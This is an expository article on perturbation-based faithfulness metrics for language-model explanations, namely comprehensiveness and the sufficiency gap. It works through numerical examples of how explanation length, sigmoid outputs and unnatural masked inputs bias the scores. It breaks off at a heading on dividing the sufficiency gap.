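# Comparing the faithfulness of explanations that perturb different numbers of tokens

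## What does a perturbation-based faithfulness score measure?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an output from them, such as the label "positive" for a film review or the next word of a reply. A common kind of explanation lists the input tokens that the output is thought to depend on, such as the two or three words that made a review count as positive. A perturbation-based faithfulness score tests such an explanation. The tester deletes or masks either the listed tokens or all the others, runs the model again, and measures how much the output changes.

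The experiment substitutes for checking an explanation directly against a correct one, as one can do with a classifier's labels. No correct explanations are available for this check, because writing them would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations.

### From importance scores to explanations

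Most explanations of this kind start from importance scores. A method gives each of the n tokens in an input a score, written a₁, …, aₙ, and a larger score means that the token contributed more to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main families of methods. Perturbation methods remove or mask one token at a time and take the resulting change in the output as that token's score. (The same operation is also used to test explanations.) Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the language model's behaviour around one input. Shapley methods average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. Some researchers also take scores from the attention weights, which govern how a model mixes information between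 positions in the text.

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Someone who runs two methods will therefore usually get two different explanations and need a way to choose between them.

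Few people want to see all n scores, so an explanation normally presents only part of the information in them. The simplest form is an unordered set of highlighted tokens that all count equally, often called a rationale. A full ranking keeps the order, and its top few tokens can be used when a set is needed.

Other forms of explanation list combinations of tokens. In Sun's fact-checking example, a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The most important single tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but that list doesn't show that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence. An explanation made of token pairs can show such links, as in ("Rodney", "Rodney") or ("USA", "California"). Isolated pairs can be hard to understand, so another form pairs spans, which are runs of neighbouring tokens, such as ("the most populous county in the USA", "Los Angeles County").

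Items that are easier to read contain more tokens. The top item of an explanation contains one token if the items are single tokens, two if they are pairs, and more than two if they are pairs of spans, as Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) note in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. The county example above covers ten words, so "the top three items" can mean three tokens or thirty. The quantity that matters for testing is the explanation length, k, which is the number of distinct input tokens that the explanation names. Two pairs that share the same occurrence of "USA" therefore count as three tokens, not four.

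### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Researchers usually gauge plausibility by checking how closely the highlighted words resemble those that human annotators marked, or by asking people for their opinion (Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020). Neither method shows what the model used. Lenders in the United States, for example, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and a plausible reason may not be the real one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,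 observe that without faithfulness a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when the real basis was a protected characteristic.

In an early measurement, the method that agreed better with human judgment picked out words whose removal affected the model's output less. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the supporting evidence. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's prediction by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention. The classifier was small by present standards, and the figures are best read as an illustration of how the two measures can differ.

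### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap

The two measures that DeYoung and colleagues defined for this purpose remain in wide use. Write p(x) for the probability that a model assigns, on the full input x, to the class it predicts there. Write R for the set of k tokens that an explanation names, and x∖R for the input without them. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(R)

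Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the named tokens are deleted, and higher is better. The sufficiency gap is the fall when only the named tokens remain, and lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues call the second measure "sufficiency"; "gap" is added here because it measures a shortfall. Both formulas keep the class fixed, so if the model switches from "positive" to "negative" after a deletion, the tester still uses the probability of "positive".

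In an example with invented probabilities, a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb". Each of the sentence's eight words counts as one token. An explanation names one word, "superb", so k is 1.

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester deletes "superb" and runs the classifier on "The plot drags but the acting is". The probability of "positive" drops to 0.35, so the score is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. To measure the sufficiency gap, the tester keeps "superb" and deletes the rest. The probability of "positive" is now 0.85, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The explanation does well on both measures.

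Comprehensiveness perturbs the k tokens in the explanation (here, one), while the sufficiency gap perturbs the other n − k (here, seven). With a longer explanation, comprehensiveness therefore perturbs more tokens and the sufficiency gap fewer. Deleting a set of tokens R is the same as keeping only the tokens outside R, so the comprehensiveness of R equals the sufficiency gap of the remaining tokens.

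A comprehensiveness near zero means that the model gives nearly the same output without the named tokens. A negative value means that the probability rose when they were removed, which is unexpected if they were the reason for the prediction. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies both measures to language models with some of their attention layers removed, treats negative comprehensiveness as a sign that the importance scores may be unfaithful. The sufficiency gap can also be negative. When DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average gap was −0.154, meaning that the classifier on average gave its original answer a higher probability on the selected fragments than on the whole passage.

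Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pair as separating "necessary" evidence from "nearly sufficient" evidence. Suppose an explanation selects only "superb" in the review "A superb, brilliant film". That word alone may be enough for a confident "positive", so the sufficiency gap is small. But deleting it leaves "brilliant", which supports the same prediction, so comprehensiveness is small as well. The explanation therefore scores well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, and both scores accurately reflect the model's behavior.

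Shanklin and colleagues give a numerical example in which sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The input has four features, and each explanation names two of them. Rescaled to probabilities, the explanation that names the second and third features has a sufficiency gap of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75. The one that names the third and fourth has a gap of 0.70 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95. The first explanation is better on sufficiency, where a smaller gap is better, but the second is better on comprehensiveness. Length cannot cause the disagreement, since both explanations name two features. Shanklin and colleagues attribute it to the ambiguity of highlighting words without saying what the highlight means. A reader can take it to mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it, and each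 reading calls for a different test. This seems right, and it limits what any correction for length can achieve.

The formulas also don't specify how to "remove" a token. DeYoung and colleagues delete tokens. Sun and colleagues replace them with a mask token, a placeholder that keeps the position but hides the word. Other researchers alter the model's internal representations of the tokens, partly to avoid feeding it unnatural text. Sun and colleagues caution that any such intervention may produce inputs unlike normal text or remove useful context, and they recommend treating the scores as specific diagnostic tests.

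### Opposite signs and different units

Anyone who compares published scores has to check whether higher or lower is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two names with the signs reversed. It works with whole sentences of a prompt and measures how much of the original output survives. Its "sufficiency" is how much survives when the model sees only the selected sentences, so higher is better, and its "comprehensiveness" is how much survives when those sentences are removed, so lower is better. The paper also reports sufficiency minus comprehensiveness as a "faithfulness gap", which should be large and is a different quantity from the sufficiency gap.

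Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein instead record whether the predicted class changes and ignore the probability. Under their formulas, an explanation scores 1 for comprehensiveness if deleting the tokens it names changes the prediction, and 1 for sufficiency if the prediction stays the same when the model sees those tokens alone. Higher sufficiency is therefore better. The captions of their result figures say that lower is better, but the formula is safer to rely on.

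For the explanation "superb" in the example sentence, the three conventions give these numbers:

| Convention | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.55, higher is better | 0.05, lower is better |
| Output retained (as in Rezaee and colleagues, with probability as the measure) | 0.35, lower is better | 0.85, higher is better |
| Prediction changed or kept (Sun and colleagues) | 1, higher is better | 1, higher is better |

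A reversed sign is harmless once noticed, because the first two rows contain the same information, but counting changed predictions loses information. With two classes, a deletion that lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 is not counted because the prediction stays the same, while a much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 is counted because the prediction changes. From here on, comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap refer to falls in probability, or in whatever output score an experiment uses, unless the text mentions a count.

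### Two explanations, two lengths

Suppose a second method explains the same prediction with three words, "but", "acting" and "superb". Deleting them leaves "The plot drags the is", which the classifier scores at 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. Keeping only those three words gives 0.88, which is 0.02 below the score for the full sentence.

| Explanation | k | Tokens perturbed for comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness | Tokens perturbed for the sufficiency gap | Sufficiency gap |
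|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 7 | 0.05 |
| "but", "acting", "superb" | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.02 |

The longer explanation scores better on both measures, but it is much less clear whether it is more faithful, because the two scores come from perturbing different numbers of tokens. Sun and colleagues say that differing token counts make results hard to compare across types of explanation, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual metrics may unfairly penalise methods whose perturbations remove different amounts of information. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question when they proposed these formulas, and they avoided part of the problem by fixing an explanation length for each dataset or averaging over several lengths. Dembinsky and colleagues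 sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and still found no consensus on which to use.

The scores in the table fit at least two explanations for the extra 0.15 of comprehensiveness. The classifier may well have used both "but" and "acting", since "but" turns the sentence from a complaint into praise and "acting" is the thing praised. Or removing any two more words might have lowered the probability about as much, since the remaining text, "The plot drags the is", is barely grammatical.

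## Why does the score rise when more tokens are changed?

Part of the rise is arithmetic and has nothing to do with the quality of the explanation. Suppose a tester ranks the n tokens of an input, deletes them one at a time in that order, and records how far the output has fallen after each deletion. Write D(k) for the fall after k deletions, which is also the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names the top k tokens. The two ends of the curve are:

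D(0) = p(x) − p(x) = 0

D(n) = p(x) − p(∅)

Here ∅ is the empty input. The ranking affects neither value, since every ranking starts with the full text and ends with no text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) calls D(n) the null difference.

The n steps between the two ends of the curve add up to the null difference, so the average step is the null difference divided by n. If the null difference is positive, the curve must rise overall, even if the tester deletes the tokens in random order. A better ranking puts the large steps earlier, but the curve ends at the same height for every ranking.

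The sufficiency gap equals the null difference when no tokens are kept and zero when all n tokens are kept. Since a lower gap is better, this score also improves overall as the explanation gets longer. A longer explanation means more perturbed tokens for comprehensiveness and fewer for sufficiency, but it helps on both measures, so neither offsets the effect of length on the other. Carton and colleagues point out that a rationale with many irrelevant tokens can still score well on both, and that the extreme case is a rationale consisting of the entire text. Such a rationale tells the reader nothing, yet its comprehensiveness is the full null difference and its sufficiency gap is zero.

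The size of the advantage depends on the null difference, which varies a good deal. One of the datasets that Carton and colleagues examined contains Wikipedia comments, and the model has to say whether each is a personal attack. For the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the model's probability of "no attack" was only about 0.03 higher than for an empty input, because the model had learned to predict "no attack" by default. A longer explanation has almost nothing to gain there. The null difference can even be negative. If a model gives its predicted class 0.80 on the full text and 0.95 on an empty input, the curve runs from 0 down to −0.15, and long explanations tend to have worse comprehensiveness than short ones. (Carton and colleagues clip negative values to zero, which hides this case.)

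### A ten-token example

A model simple enough to calculate by hand shows how length can outweigh good selection. The input has ten tokens. The model's output is 0.10 for an empty input, and each token that is present adds a fixed weight:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

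The weights sum to 0.80, so the output on the full input is 0.90 and the null difference is 0.80. Deleting a set of tokens lowers the output by the sum of their weights. Three explanations of the same output, A, B and C, then score as follows, with the whole input added for comparison:

| Explanation | Tokens named | k | Comprehensiveness | Best possible with k tokens | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
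| A | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Whole input | 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

B beats A on both measures even though it misses token 2, the second most important token. This is because its five lower-weight tokens have a combined weight of 0.28, more than token 2's 0.20. A and C are the best possible explanations for their number of tokens, but B is a poor choice of six tokens. Replacing token 7 with token 2 would raise B's comprehensiveness from 0.58 to 0.76.

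B's six tokens do account for 0.58 of the output, so someone who only wants to account for as much of the output as possible could reasonably prefer B. But this doesn't show that B's method is better at finding the tokens that matter.

Counting changed predictions, as Sun and colleagues do, doesn't remove the advantage of changing more tokens. Suppose the model has two classes and the prediction changes when the output falls below 0.50. Deleting the tokens in A leaves 0.40 and deleting those in B leaves 0.32, so both explanations count as successes. Deleting token 1 leaves 0.60, so C fails. The count no longer separates A from B, but adding tokens to an explanation in this model can still raise its score and never lower it.

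Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had this problem with human explanations in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. Their annotators marked pairs of related phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and the phrase in the evidence that contradicts it. The annotations had no importance scores, so the researchers could not select the top few pairs and had to perturb more tokens. They wrote that their scores were "positively correlated with the number of changed tokens" and could not be fairly compared with those for randomly chosen phrases without a correction, so they divided by the number of perturbed tokens. Phrase length varied widely even within one kind of relation. In the fact-checking data, contradicting phrases averaged 1.4 tokens when annotators marked the smallest meaningful unit and 6.5 when they marked the largest.

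### Why the rise is uneven

In the ten-token model, removing a token first has the same effect as removing it last. In most language models, the effect depends on the order of removal, so the shape of the curve depends on how the tokens combine.

One cause of unevenness is the last step of a typical classifier. The model first computes a score of any size, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability. With two classes, it can use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the logit on the full input is 4, and four tokens contribute exactly 1 each:

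| Tokens removed | Logit | Probability | Total drop | Drop from the latest removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The four tokens are equally important to the model, but removing the fourth lowers the probability about eight times as much as removing the first. An explanation that names two of them scores more than three times as high as an explanation that names one. In contrast, most of the improvement in the sufficiency gap comes from the first tokens kept. The gap is 0.25 with one token kept, 0.10 with two, and 0.03 with three.

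The acceleration eventually stops. If the input had eight such tokens and the logit fell from 4 to −4, the total drop in probability after each removal would be about 0.03, 0.10, 0.25, 0.48, 0.71, 0.86, 0.93 and 0.96. The curve is S-shaped, and removing the last few tokens hardly changes the probability. If we measured the fall in the logit instead, this curve would be a straight line, because each removal lowers the logit by exactly 1.

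Redundant or interdependent tokens bend the curve even without a sigmoid. Suppose two tokens matter, and the output is 0.90 when the model has the evidence it needs and 0.10 otherwise. In an OR case, either token is enough, as with "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier film review. In an AND case, the model needs both, as when it must match a name in a claim with the same name in the evidence. For comparison, the additive case gives each token a weight of 0.40.

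| How the tokens combine | Comprehensiveness, one token | Comprehensiveness, both | Sufficiency gap, one token | Sufficiency gap, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AND: both are needed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the OR case, the model's output falls only after both tokens are deleted, while in the AND case deleting one token causes the whole fall. Comprehensiveness scores alone would suggest that one-token explanations are worthless in the OR case and as good as two-token explanations in the AND case. The sufficiency gap supports the opposite conclusion in each case.

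Carton and colleagues found signs of both patterns in real data. They took the words that human annotators had marked as the explanation, randomly dropped between 0% and 100% of them in steps of 5%, and tracked both measures for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. If an explanation contains redundant words, dropping some of them should barely hurt sufficiency but should quickly reduce comprehensiveness, because the dropped words stay in the text when the rest of the explanation is removed. Words that work only together should give the opposite result. The marked words looked redundant in the film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They looked interdependent in two tasks that require relating one text to another, a reading-comprehension test and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. There were only six datasets, so the link with the type of task is tentative, but it suggests that no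 single curve describes how scores grow with length.

Some tokens count against the prediction, and deleting them lowers comprehensiveness. In "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the word "drags" presumably makes "positive" less likely. If a model outputs 0.30 on an empty input and adds weights of 0.40, 0.20 and −0.10 for three tokens, its full output is 0.80. Deleting the tokens in order gives total drops of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50. Keeping only the first two gives an output of 0.90 and a sufficiency gap of −0.10. Adding the third token to the explanation therefore worsens both scores.

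Large negative gaps occur in practice. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for the sets of tokens with the best scores, averaging over explanations that kept 5% to 50% of the text. One task was to infer the effect of a medical treatment from a trial report. The sets found by their best search method gave the predicted class a probability about 21 percentage points higher than the full report did. The sets may have left out evidence against the prediction, or the model may react oddly to fragments of text.

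### Damage from unnatural text

The scores are easiest to interpret if deleting a token removes that token's contribution and does nothing else. In the ten-token model, deleting tokens 9 and 10 changes nothing, because their weights are zero. With a real model, deleting two irrelevant words can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input), and the output may fall because the model handles such text badly. Both this damage and the loss of information then raise the score of an explanation that names many tokens. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, add that a model is unlikely to reason about a corrupted sentence in the way it reasoned about the original.

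High scores for arbitrary deletions suggest that the deletions damage the input, but don't prove it. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested ten recent models on written reasoning, deleting whole steps instead of tokens. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answering common-sense questions, the named steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but they beat randomly chosen sets of the same size only 19% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that such scores reflect degraded input, since removing anything lowers the output. But a chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary would produce the same result, as in the AND case. Separating the two causes requires varying the damage while holding the missing information fixed.

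Hase and colleagues came close to doing this. They chose random tokens in each input, removed those same tokens in five different ways, and compared how much accuracy fell. The models, BERT and RoBERTa, had been trained on text with some words hidden by a special mask token. When BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews, replacing the tokens' numerical representations with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than replacing the tokens with the mask token. The missing words cannot explain this difference because they were the same in both cases.

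They then retrained BERT with an extra copy of each training example, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. The retrained models lost an average of only 0.7 points of accuracy on intact text across six datasets, and were up to 23 points more accurate on text with tokens missing. The differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

Comprehensiveness fell as well. Hase and colleagues drew random sets of tokens and kept the best-scoring set for each input. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average score of these sets was 55.8 percentage points for ordinary models and 31.6 for retrained ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only slightly, from 87.4 to 84.6. The 24-point difference on the yes/no questions may not equal the share of the score due to damage, because retraining produces a different model, which may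 have learned to rely on more words at once. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that damage has more than a minor effect on the score.

Retraining also helps explain the negative sufficiency gaps. On the medical reports, the best sets still raised the probability by about 20 points after retraining, so unfamiliarity with short fragments is probably not the main cause of the negative gaps there. On the sentence-pair task, retraining moved the average gap from −1.7 points to 14.2. For a model accustomed to fragments, a few words were not enough to support the whole prediction, although they had seemed to be before retraining.

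Hase and colleagues have another objection to unnatural inputs. They imagine training a model to classify the sentiment of single words, then explaining its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. Every score would depend on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in that training, so the output would reflect factors such as the model's random initial parameters. The drop in output would be a real fact about the model, but readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. This argument seems stronger than the usual complaint that the measurement is noisy, because averaging over many inputs would not solve the problem.

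When comparing explanations of different lengths, it matters whether removing more tokens distorts the model's predictions more. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) say that, in their experience, the distortion is strongly correlated with the share of the input removed. They measure it as the shift in a model's predictions toward particular classes. In one of their examples, a model that detects brain tumours switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with a placeholder. A separate correction for each removal rate worked better than a single correction for all rates, which fits their claim.

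If removing tokens pushes a model toward "healthy", this distortion makes comprehensiveness too high for long explanations of "tumour" predictions and too low for long explanations of "healthy" ones. Sridhar and colleagues reduced the shift by adjusting only the model's final outputs, so at least some of it is a fairly consistent bias toward one class.

### The choice of replacement

No way of removing tokens has proved safe for all models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations substitute a placeholder because deletion changes the length of the text. Whether the placeholder helps seems to depend on how the model was trained. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model that predicts the next token. They counted a perturbed film-review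 sentence as out of distribution if the model found it more surprising than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing which tokens to perturb:

| What happens to the chosen tokens | Fine-tuned on the task | Instruction-tuned, used as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Attention to them set to zero | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
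| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The removal method made almost no difference for the fine-tuned version. In the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to how most people now use language models, using the mask token put nearly every sentence out of distribution. Rewriting worked much better, but it adds words that may themselves be evidence.

More recent papers disagree about masking. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, on the grounds that this removes their meaning without introducing unnatural artefacts. Basu and Chakraborty report that masking makes models that generate text one token at a time produce degenerate outputs. In their tests of GPT-2 on short film reviews, explanations based on attention weights beat random sets of equal size 60% of the time under deletion and 13%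 under masking. Together with the Gemma results, this makes the mask token a poor default for such models. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks the model's attention to the removed tokens and perturbs at most 20% of the context. The Gemma figures suggest that blocking attention does not guarantee natural input, but the 20% cap keeps most of the text in place.

The replacement that gives lower scores also varies between datasets. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or filled their positions with tokens from other examples. For a Llama model judging sentence pairs, the explanations beat random sets 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with filling. On long film reviews, the figures were 71% with deletion and 92% with filling. Basu and Chakraborty suspect that deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves too little for the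 model to work with.

Work on images suggests that this trade-off may be hard to avoid. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of replacing pixels and found that those which removed more information also produced less natural images. It also found that models still confidently assigned many fully replaced images to a class. The null difference therefore depends on the replacement, because the endpoint of the curve isn't a neutral "no information" point. If the same holds for text, a blank input and a row of fifty mask tokens could give different null differences for the same prediction.

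Picard and colleagues also found that when they started from a fully replaced image and restored the most important pixels first, 80% of the score came from images that were far out of distribution. When they instead removed pixels from the intact image, most of the score came from images that still looked fairly natural. In text, measuring the sufficiency gap of a short explanation resembles the first procedure, since the model receives only a few isolated words. Lengthening the explanation makes that input more natural, which can shrink the gap even if the added words are irrelevant. It also makes the input for comprehensiveness less natural, which can raise that score. Unnatural inputs can therefore favour longer explanations on both measures, just as the endpoints do.

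The damage an edit does also depends on the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones on standard language-understanding tasks with perturbed inputs, including texts without nouns. The smaller models keep much of their accuracy on such inputs. To test whether the large models were robust because they had seen the tests before, the researchers wrote 368 new items, some in the style of a familiar benchmark and some without its cues. All eight large models handled missing nouns better on the items in the benchmark's style. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the robustness to shortcuts in the datasets, superficial cues that survive the deletions. A flat curve on a familiar benchmark may therefore mean only that the remaining words are enough to predict the answer, and the same model's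 score could rise much more steeply on other text.

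## What happens when the score is divided by the number of changed tokens?

An obvious correction for the number of deleted tokens is to divide by it:

per-token comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖R)) / k

The result is the average fall in the output per deleted token. For the ten-token model of the previous section, it gives:

| Explanation | k | Comprehensiveness | Per-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
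| A (tokens 1 and 2) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B (tokens 1 and 3 to 7) | 6 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| C (token 1) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Whole input | 10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Dividing by the number of changed tokens puts A far ahead of B, which seems right given B's poor choice of tokens. It also moves the whole input from first place to last. But C, which is A without token 2, now comes first. It's hard to see why leaving out an important token should make an explanation more faithful.

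### Why one token wins

C's win does not depend on the particular weights. Suppose that a model is additive and that a method ranks the tokens correctly, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ. The per-token score of the top k tokens is then the mean of the k largest weights:

M(k) = (w₁ + … + wₖ) / k

Adding the next token changes this mean by

M(k+1) − M(k) = (wₖ₊₁ − M(k)) / (k+1)

Each added token's weight is no larger than any of the k weights already in the mean, so adding it cannot raise the mean, which is the per-token score. The score stays level only as long as all the named tokens have equal weights. In the ten-token model it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, 0.20, 0.17 and so on, down to 0.08 for the whole input.

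If researchers let explanation length vary between methods, a method can get the best per-token score by selecting only its top token. The per-token score therefore encourages explanations that are too short, whereas raw comprehensiveness can be raised by adding unnecessary tokens.

The score can rise if the ranking is poor. For example, it rises from 0.10 to 0.20 if a method ranks token 3 first and token 1 second. Adding a token raises the per-token score exactly when the extra fall it causes is larger than the average fall so far, D(k)/k. In an additive model, this always means that the method ranked some token too low, but in other models it can happen without any error in the ranking.

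### When division favours longer explanations

The sigmoid example, with eight equal tokens and a starting logit of 4, is such a case:

| Tokens removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total drop in probability | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Drop per token | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

All eight tokens affect the model's output equally, but an explanation that includes four of them scores about four times as high per token as an explanation that includes only one. The score per token peaks at six tokens, where it is very slightly higher than at five.

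The direction of the bias depends on the model's initial confidence. If the logit starts at 0.5 instead of 4, the model is already on the steep part of the sigmoid, and the per-token score falls immediately, from 0.24 for one token to 0.22 for two. A dataset normally contains both confident and uncertain predictions, so an average per-token score can mix a bias toward long explanations with a bias toward short ones. I don't expect the two to cancel, and you can't tell from the average which one dominates.

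Measuring the fall in the logit removes this problem, because every token in the example then scores 1, whatever the explanation length. But this is the additive case again. When the tokens contribute unequally to the logit, the proof above applies and the one-token explanation again scores highest.

### Tokens that work together

Division also treats pairs of tokens oddly. These are the per-token scores for the OR, additive and AND cases, in which removing both tokens always lowers the output by 0.80:

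| How the tokens combine | One token named | Both tokens named |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 0.40 |
| Additive | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AND: both are needed | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the AND case, the complete explanation gets half the score of an incomplete one. In the fact-checking example, naming both occurrences of "Rodney" would score 0.40, while naming only one would score 0.80. The penalty grows with the number of tokens the model needs together. If it needed five, naming all of them would score 0.16, while naming any one would still score 0.80.

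In the OR case, an explanation that names one token has a raw score of zero, so division leaves it at zero. The complete pair scores 0.40 per token in all three cases, so the per-token score of a complete explanation cannot be used to tell how its tokens combine.

### Evidence from graphs and text

Figures from graph neural networks help show which bias is more common in trained models. These networks classify sets of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the words in a parsed sentence, by repeatedly combining each item's numerical representation with those of its neighbours. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) tested four explanation methods on six datasets, using explanations that named either five or ten links of a graph. They reported the average fall in probability when those links were removed.

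Going from five links to ten increased the fall in 22 of the 24 combinations of method and dataset, but more than doubled it in only one. Dividing the fall by the number of links would therefore rank the five-link explanations higher in the other 23. For example, with the method GNNExplainer on a set of molecules that may cause mutations, the fall was 0.226 for five links and 0.293 for ten, or 0.045 and 0.029 per link. The exception was a gradient method on artificial graphs, each containing a hidden ring or house shape, where the fall increased from 0.087 to 0.195. Each shape is made up of several links, which may be why removing more of them had a disproportionate effect.

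These are averages over many graphs, and they concern links rather than tokens, but they suggest that the bias toward short explanations is by far the more common of the two.

Few text studies seem to divide by the number of perturbed tokens. The clearest case is the study of human-marked phrases by Ray Choudhury and colleagues, who tested six fine-tuned BERT-family models. Pairs of short phrases generally had higher per-token comprehensiveness than pairs of long ones. The researchers expected this because long phrases may contain unnecessary tokens.

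That may be true, but dividing by the number of tokens would tend to produce the same result by itself. In the fact-checking data, the long contradicting phrases had about 4.6 times as many tokens as the short ones, so removing them would have to lower the probability 4.6 times as much to reach the same per-token score. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so if removing the short phrases lowers it by more than about 0.22, long phrases of average length cannot match their score, however well the annotators chose them.

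Their comparison with random phrases is more informative. They drew the number of random phrase pairs and the length of each phrase from the same distributions as in the human annotations, so dividing by the number of changed tokens affects both kinds of pairs about equally. For every label in both tasks, the short phrase pairs most relevant to the label, such as contradicting phrases where the evidence refutes the claim, scored better than random pairs.

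The long phrases did worse, mostly scoring below the baselines in the fact-checking task. Ray Choudhury and colleagues again suspect that extraneous words are the cause, but this explanation seems incomplete, because random phrases of similar length should contain at least as many.

When the number of changed tokens varies this much, the average per-token score also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose that deleting one token lowers the output by 0.30 on one input, and deleting ten lowers it by 0.80 on another. The mean of the two per-token scores is 0.19, but the total fall divided by the total number of deleted tokens is 0.10. The first calculation weights inputs equally, while the second weights deleted tokens equally. Neither is wrong, but a study should specify which it uses.

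In later work, Sun and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the phrase study, instead made every type of explanation perturb the same number of tokens. Sun still does so in 2026.

### Dividing the sufficiency gap

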